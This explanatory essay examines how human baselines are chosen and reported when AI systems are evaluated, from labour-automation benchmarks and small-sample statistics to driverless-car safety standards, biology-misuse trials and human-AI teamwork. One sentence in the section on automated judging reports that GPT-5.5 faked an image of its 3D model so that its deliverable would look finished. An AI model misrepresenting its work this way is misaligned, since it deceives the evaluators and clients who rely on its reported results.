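The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% in July. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

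Better working conditions probably account for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise drafts.

The original professionals would score 100% by definition, since each would be compared with their own work. A second professional would score lower. If the two are equally skilled and evaluators consider their work equally good on 20% of projects, each should win half of the rest, so the second would pass on 60% of all projects.

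The second professional's score could be lower still, because the index uses only successful deliverables as its standard. If a quarter of the attempts failed to meet the brief and 60% of the rest passed, the score would be 45%. These figures are invented, but they show that a score of 41.3% need not be far below that of a typical professional. Testing a second group of freelancers on the same projects would show whether it is.

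The score does support the narrower conclusion that Claude Fable 5.2 was subhuman relative to the work these professionals had delivered. Its work was worse than the professional's on 58.7% of projects, so it can have been better on at most 41.3%. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 35% to 48%, which is still below 50%.

A report that separates wins from ties supports firmer conclusions. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, also compares AI work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. With the same share of ties, a worker as good as the professional would win 43% and lose 43%. The baseline for the model's combined score of 74% (wins plus ties) should therefore be 57%, not 100%.

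These scores also depend on the evaluators. In the first Remote Labor Index study, Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost all the AI work failed, which made high agreement easy to reach. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

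Automated evaluation has been less reliable than human evaluation. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

### What two or three people can show

Many human baselines rest on only two or three people per task. A confidence interval shows how little such a baseline can support. Suppose three specialists score 50, 60 and 70 on a test. Their mean is 60 and their standard deviation, *s*, is 10. For *n* people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the population mean is:

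mean ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

The multiplier *t* accounts for how poorly a small sample estimates the spread. For three people it is 4.30, so the interval is 60 ± 4.30 × 10 ÷ √3, or about 35 to 85. In the next table, the number of people changes while the mean stays at 60 and the standard deviation at 10.

| People | Multiplier *t* | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | The whole scale from 0 to 100 |
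| 3 | 4.30 | 35 to 85 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 53 to 67 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 56 to 64 |

An AI system that scores 70 is clearly above the specialist mean if 10 specialists were tested, but not if only three were. The formula assumes that the specialists are a random sample and that their scores roughly follow a bell curve. If they are all volunteers from one laboratory, the interval could be narrow but centered on the wrong mean.

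Suppose instead that the AI system scores 60, the same as the three specialists' mean. This tie doesn't show whether the AI is better than, worse than or level with specialists, because the true specialist mean could easily be 45, which would put the AI 15 points ahead, or 75, which would put it 15 points behind.

To show that the AI matches specialists, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, then test enough specialists to rule out a larger one. If specialists' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the accepted difference were 5 points, this would take at least 18 specialists, even if their mean exactly equaled the AI's score. Asking three specialists more questions would measure those three more precisely but reveal little about other specialists.

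Combining several tasks can reduce the uncertainty. On AppSci-Bench's slide-making task alone, the two people scored 0.43 and 0.64, and the confidence interval for the mean covers every possible score. Across all seven tasks, people scored 0.04 higher than the AI agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.18 higher. This interval is far more informative than the result from any single task, but it still doesn't show which side was better.

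### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers most of the details needed to judge a human baseline. It has two levels, a minimum and full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | Method of recruitment |
| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Measures of uncertainty and reasons for the choice of statistics |
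| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time spent on a typical question |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, or how | Quality checks |
| No human baseline | Reason for leaving it out, and another point of comparison | Evidence for that reason, and the main uncertainties in the comparison |

The developer's own report must include the details about the human baseline, even if another organisation tested the participants. Where relevant, it must also explain how the evaluators handled questions with ambiguous answers. These requirements would have exposed many of the problems with the ImageNet and SuperGLUE baselines.

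In a safety report, poorly motivated participants could make the human baseline too low and the model seem more dangerous than it is. If a report has no human baseline, the developer can compare the model with a more capable one or ask experts what score would be worrying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that repeated comparisons with other models can hide a gradual rise in dangerous ability, because the models used for comparison are improving too.

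The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer can disclose a weak baseline and still comply. In its invented example of good reporting, 15 experts have a mean score of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be above the experts' mean but within the interval, and a reader who saw only the mean could easily take the eight-point lead as proof that the model was better than experts.

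## Which baseline suits which decision

Even a large and carefully reported human baseline can be wrong for the decision at hand. A city choosing between driverless taxis and professional drivers learns little from the crash rate of all motorists, however precisely researchers have measured it. The argument for starting from the decision runs as follows:

1. Deciding whether to use an AI system means choosing between using it and doing something else.
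2. The gain or loss from using it is the difference between the two outcomes.
3. A human baseline helps with the decision if it represents what people would do without the system.
4. Those people, and what they would do, vary from one decision to the next.
5. Therefore no single human baseline suits every decision.

| Decision | What would happen without the AI | Baseline this suggests |
|---|---|---|
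| Replace a taxi company's drivers | The drivers keep working | Those drivers |
| Allow driverless cars on public roads | Many kinds of people keep driving | The mix of drivers whom the cars would replace |
| Release a model that knows a lot of biology | People who want to misuse biology search the internet | Novices with internet access |
| Give employees an AI assistant | They work without it | The same employees, unassisted |

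The third premise is the weakest. It fits a choice between a machine and a person, but a regulator also decides what standard of driving to require, and may require better driving than people currently manage.

Scientific claims often involve no such choice, and the hypothesis determines the baseline instead. Someone who claims that no person can beat a program at chess has to test it against the best players, because beating a representative sample of adults would not support the claim. A claim that a network recognises objects as people do requires a comparison with ordinary people, including their mistakes. The right baseline therefore depends on the question, whether or not it comes from a practical decision.

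Choosing a baseline to suit each decision lets a developer pick whichever question makes its product look best, and results against different baselines are hard to compare over time. A fixed baseline is better for tracking progress from year to year. When a test is meant to inform a decision, developers can reduce the temptation to pick a favorable question by naming the decision and the baseline before they run it.

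### The replacement rule

For deployment, the argument leads to a simple calculation. For each kind of driver that an automated system replaces, multiply the miles moved to the system by the difference in crash rates, then add up the results:

change in crashes = sum of [miles moved × (system's crash rate − replaced drivers' crash rate)]

Suppose a system has 3.5 crashes per million miles, average drivers have 4 and professional drivers have 3. If the system takes over 10 million miles from average drivers, there are 5 fewer crashes, but if it takes over the same distance from professionals, there are 5 more. Whether a system that is safer than the average driver makes the roads safer therefore depends on which drivers it replaces.

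Some of the system's miles may not replace any human driving, because people may take trips they would otherwise have skipped or walked, and taxis drive empty between passengers. The replaced crash rate for those extra miles is zero. The next table applies the rule to 100 million miles.

| Source of the miles | Miles (millions) | Replaced crash rate per million | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
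| Average drivers | 60 | 4 | 30 fewer |
| Professional drivers | 20 | 3 | 10 more |
| Extra miles | 20 | 0 | 70 more |
| Total | 100 | | 50 more |

Extra miles account for most of the lost safety benefit here because the system is only slightly safer than the people it replaces. Its crash rate is 12.5% lower than that of average drivers, so if all its other miles replace theirs, it stops reducing crashes once extra miles make up 12.5% of its total. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human baseline in the Insurance Institute's study, so its extra miles would have to reach about 68% of the total.

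The human crash rate used as the baseline has to be the rate for the trips the system actually takes over. If a late-night service mainly replaces drunk drivers who have 20 crashes per million miles, each million miles it drives prevents 16.5 crashes. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly told the UK government that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

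The rule also assumes that the new cars don't change how often everybody else crashes. It counts a scrape and a death equally unless researchers apply it separately to each kind of harm. With those cautions, it also works for other jobs if cases replace miles and errors replace crashes. An AI that reads X-rays at night in a hospital with no radiologist on duty may replace a junior doctor's reading or a wait until morning, so the radiologists' accuracy would be the wrong baseline.

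### How safe is safe enough

The Insurance Institute's July 2026 study of Waymo's crash rate drew opposite reactions. The head of GHSA, the association of US state road safety offices, called for "progress, not perfection" in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Streetsblog, a transport news site, accepted the same figures in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* but called "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. They disagreed about what the human baseline should decide.

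**Better than average.** GHSA's case rests on the deaths that waiting would cause. Human driving kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States. If automated cars took over a tenth of all driving and had a death rate 20% below that of the drivers they replaced, each year of delay would lead to about 720 more deaths (36,000 × 0.1 × 0.2). In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND simulated this choice in *The Enemy of Good*. Allowing cars that were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios than waiting for cars 75% or 90% safer.

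A car that is safer than the average driver may still be no safer than the drivers it replaces. If those drivers were already 20% safer than average, a car that is also 20% safer than average would save no lives, rather than 720. A regulator also has to act before anyone knows the car's death rate well. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation from German accident data that proving a car about twice as good as human drivers on fatal accidents would take 6.62 billion test kilometres. This uncertainty is a reason to start with a small fleet and watch it closely, but it doesn't show that a long delay would be safer.

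Some people prefer **a careful and competent driver** as the baseline because the average includes drunk and distracted driving, which the law forbids. They argue that a company should not get an allowance for offences that there is no reason for its machine to commit. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that matching careful and competent drivers would improve road safety, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above that. In workshops for the government, members of the public moderately supported the standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

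Critics reply that the standard is too vague to measure, and many workshop participants also found it ambiguous. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, break it into ten traits, including anticipation, patience and communication. A car that parks across two spaces, in their example, is safe but not competent. Traits like these can guide a test of behaviour, but they don't give a crash rate. Wang and colleagues note that removing careless drivers from the statistics would increase the required test distance. If careful drivers' fatal accident rate were a third below the average, proving a car twice as good as them would take about 10 billion kilometres, 50% more than for the average driver.

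Someone who wants to know how well an automated car's software drives should compare it with sober drivers in modern cars. Automated cars are usually new, with good brakes and airbags, so comparing them with old cars credits the software for the car's equipment. Comparing them with drunk drivers credits the software for avoiding drunk driving, which a taxi driver would also avoid.

But old cars and drunk drivers are part of what automated cars would replace, so leaving them out of the baseline for a deployment decision would understate the benefit. The stricter baseline fits that decision only if the real alternative is a new car with a sober driver, as it might be for a taxi company renewing its fleet. Streetsblog goes further and proposes public transport as the alternative, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport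 passengers. That is a strong argument for a city deciding whether to fund buses, but a weaker one for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, unless banning them would put more people on buses.

**A better average doesn't excuse negligence or shifting risk onto others.** A motorist who runs a red light can't offer years of safe driving as a defence, and it's hard to see why a company should be able to. Wang and colleagues describe a rule from Philip Koopman and William Widen under which an automated vehicle is to blame for a crash that a careful and competent driver would have avoided in the same situation. Averages can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose a new fleet cuts injuries to people in cars from 80 to 40 but raises injuries to pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total injuries fall by 30%, but injuries to pedestrians, who may never use the service, rise by 50%.

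Streetsblog points to harms that crash counts omit, such as Waymo cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. GHSA warns against the opposite mistake of overreacting to "a single viral video". Both can be right, because a fleet's overall record can justify keeping it on the road while a negligent act justifies compensation, a fine or a compulsory software fix. It is harder to decide what to do when a system shifts risk from one group to another. A rule that no group may ever be worse off could block a system that saves many lives, and it would be difficult to apply to numbers as small as Waymo's three crashes with cyclists.

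An absolute safety standard may be a better benchmark for automated driving than human performance. The UK's road safety strategy treats human error as inevitable but deaths and serious injuries as avoidable. Engineers can redesign a machine after each failure, so its failures are arguably less excusable than a person's. A fixed limit also avoids most of the arguments about which humans to include in the baseline.

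The UK government replies that zero collisions would be unrealistic for cars that share the road with people. Refusing every car that falls short would also leave worse human drivers on the road. Absolute standards work better when the task is narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated valet parking systems to avoid all collisions in the direction of travel, but it also limits their speed to 30 km/h. With the braking values that EU rules use for other automated cars, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 30 km/h and 1.3 m from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore come close to eliminating these collisions by making the car drive very slowly, which is acceptable in a car park but not on a main road.

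### What the law requires

None of the main legal standards is simply "safer than the average driver".

| Rules | Human comparison | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, plus better road safety overall | In law, but the safety principles are still a draft |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
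| UN Regulation 185 | A competent and careful driver | Draft |
| UN global technical regulation | A competent and careful driver | Approved in June 2026, for countries to write into their own law |

The UK Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The second is that road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without those vehicles. This second aim is close to the replacement rule, because it depends on whose driving the vehicles replace and how much traffic they add.

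The UK government published its draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. It chose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers rather than a higher one, partly because extra requirements could delay deployment. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British insurance brokers' association (BIBA, 2026). The draft has ten principles, which cover behaviour such as vehicle control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

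The government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall. They probably will if they mostly replace ordinary drivers, but a fleet could pass every test of behaviour and still lead to more crashes by increasing the total miles driven. The Act requires ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year, which gives them a chance to check whether safety has improved.

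The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of the legal phrase "careful and competent driver" for automated lane keeping systems. Such a driver would be someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could establish a human baseline by recruiting people who meet this standard and measuring their driving in a simulator or on a track.

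*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if an automated vehicle poses a higher overall risk to its occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The baseline for an automated bus is therefore a manually driven bus, not a private car. Manufacturers must also consider any available data on competently and carefully driven vehicles when they set their safety targets.

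The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. This target comes from accident data on human-driven buses, coaches, lorries and cars, although it looks like an absolute standard. Counting by the hour also favours slow vehicles. In 10 million hours, a shuttle that averages 10 mph covers 100 million miles and a car that averages 50 mph covers 500 million, so the same target is five times as strict per mile for the car.

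Other parts of the regulation don't depend on human performance. When another vehicle cuts in, the rule assumes that the automated car starts braking in 0.1 seconds, compared with the 0.63 seconds that Engström and colleagues' formula gives for a person facing a sudden danger. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the automated car must avoid the collision if at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact. A person with the same brakes who took 0.63 seconds to respond would need about 2.2 seconds. The regulation also addresses shifted risk by forbidding the car to put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside.

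The UN rules are the least settled. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported their approval in June and said they were expected to take effect in about a month. However, a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July started a six-month objection period for UN Regulation 185, which will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. By contrast, countries may incorporate the companion text, a global technical regulation, into their domestic law once the UN has established it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

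Under the guidance proposed for UNECE, manufacturers could apply the standard using a reference driver, tests of behaviour or both, and would have to account for national differences. Two cars could therefore meet the same UN standard while being measured against quite different human baselines.

### Misuse and the novice with internet access

When the concern is that someone might use an AI model to cause harm, the relevant baseline is what that person could do without the model. An expert is usually the wrong baseline, because a model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be little help to a beginner who has never held a pipette. Even a model that scores below the virologists could be dangerous if it explains the steps that beginners usually get wrong.

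Novices are the main concern because there are many of them and most can't do the work unaided, whereas experts already have the skills. The comparison group needs ordinary internet access because people can already find textbooks, videos and published methods online. Comparing AI users with people who have no information at all would credit the model with information a search engine could have provided.

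*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The core set was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not significant.

Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it. Results for individual tasks tended to favor the AI group. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into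 competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

A baseline of novices with "ordinary internet access" now includes some help from AI, because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Researchers measuring the total effect of AI would have to block those answers. A developer deciding whether to release one more model should leave them in, because they will be available whether or not it releases the model.

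A novice baseline suits only some kinds of misuse. If a state laboratory might use the model, the evaluation should compare skilled scientists working with and without it. A small improvement among a few people who are already close to success could add as much risk as a large improvement among thousands of beginners who would still fail.

### Measuring people with AI

Misuse trials measure a person and a model together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to do the same for ordinary work. They object to the convention of treating a problem as solved when an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. They argue that this steers developers towards replacing workers and away from useful abilities such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn.

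The most accurate AI isn't always the best partner. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that making a system more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people had trouble predicting when the system would be wrong. Suppose model A scores 80 alone and model B scores 75, but employees score 85 with A and 90 with B. A leaderboard that tests models alone would rank A first, but a company choosing a model for its employees to use should buy B.

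People's performance with AI also depends on how they use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Zenan Chen and Jason Chan on creative work, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when they used a language model for feedback on their own writing. Experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A single score for "people with AI" would average over these differences.

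There are good reasons to keep the older practice of testing AI alone. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this and propose cheap tests of the AI alone for initial screening, simulated users for early development, and real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They also agree that driverless cars need thorough testing on their own, since a passenger in the back seat can't correct the car's mistakes.

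The economic argument is weaker. Benchmarks influence what developers work on, but companies also automate jobs to save money, and a new kind of leaderboard wouldn't remove that incentive. A test of human-AI teamwork could even speed up replacement if it showed that the human added nothing.

That possibility is a reason to measure more than the team's performance. For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving software developers real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person and an AI taking turns. An employer could compare the results, including those for unaided people, which AppSci-Bench lacked, to decide whether to provide the AI as an assistant, hand the task over to it, or leave the work as it is.

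Kulveit and colleagues would also test each person without AI before and after the assisted session. An assistant that raises this month's output may leave people less able to do the work themselves. An employer would want to know whether this has happened before relying on those people to catch the AI's mistakes.
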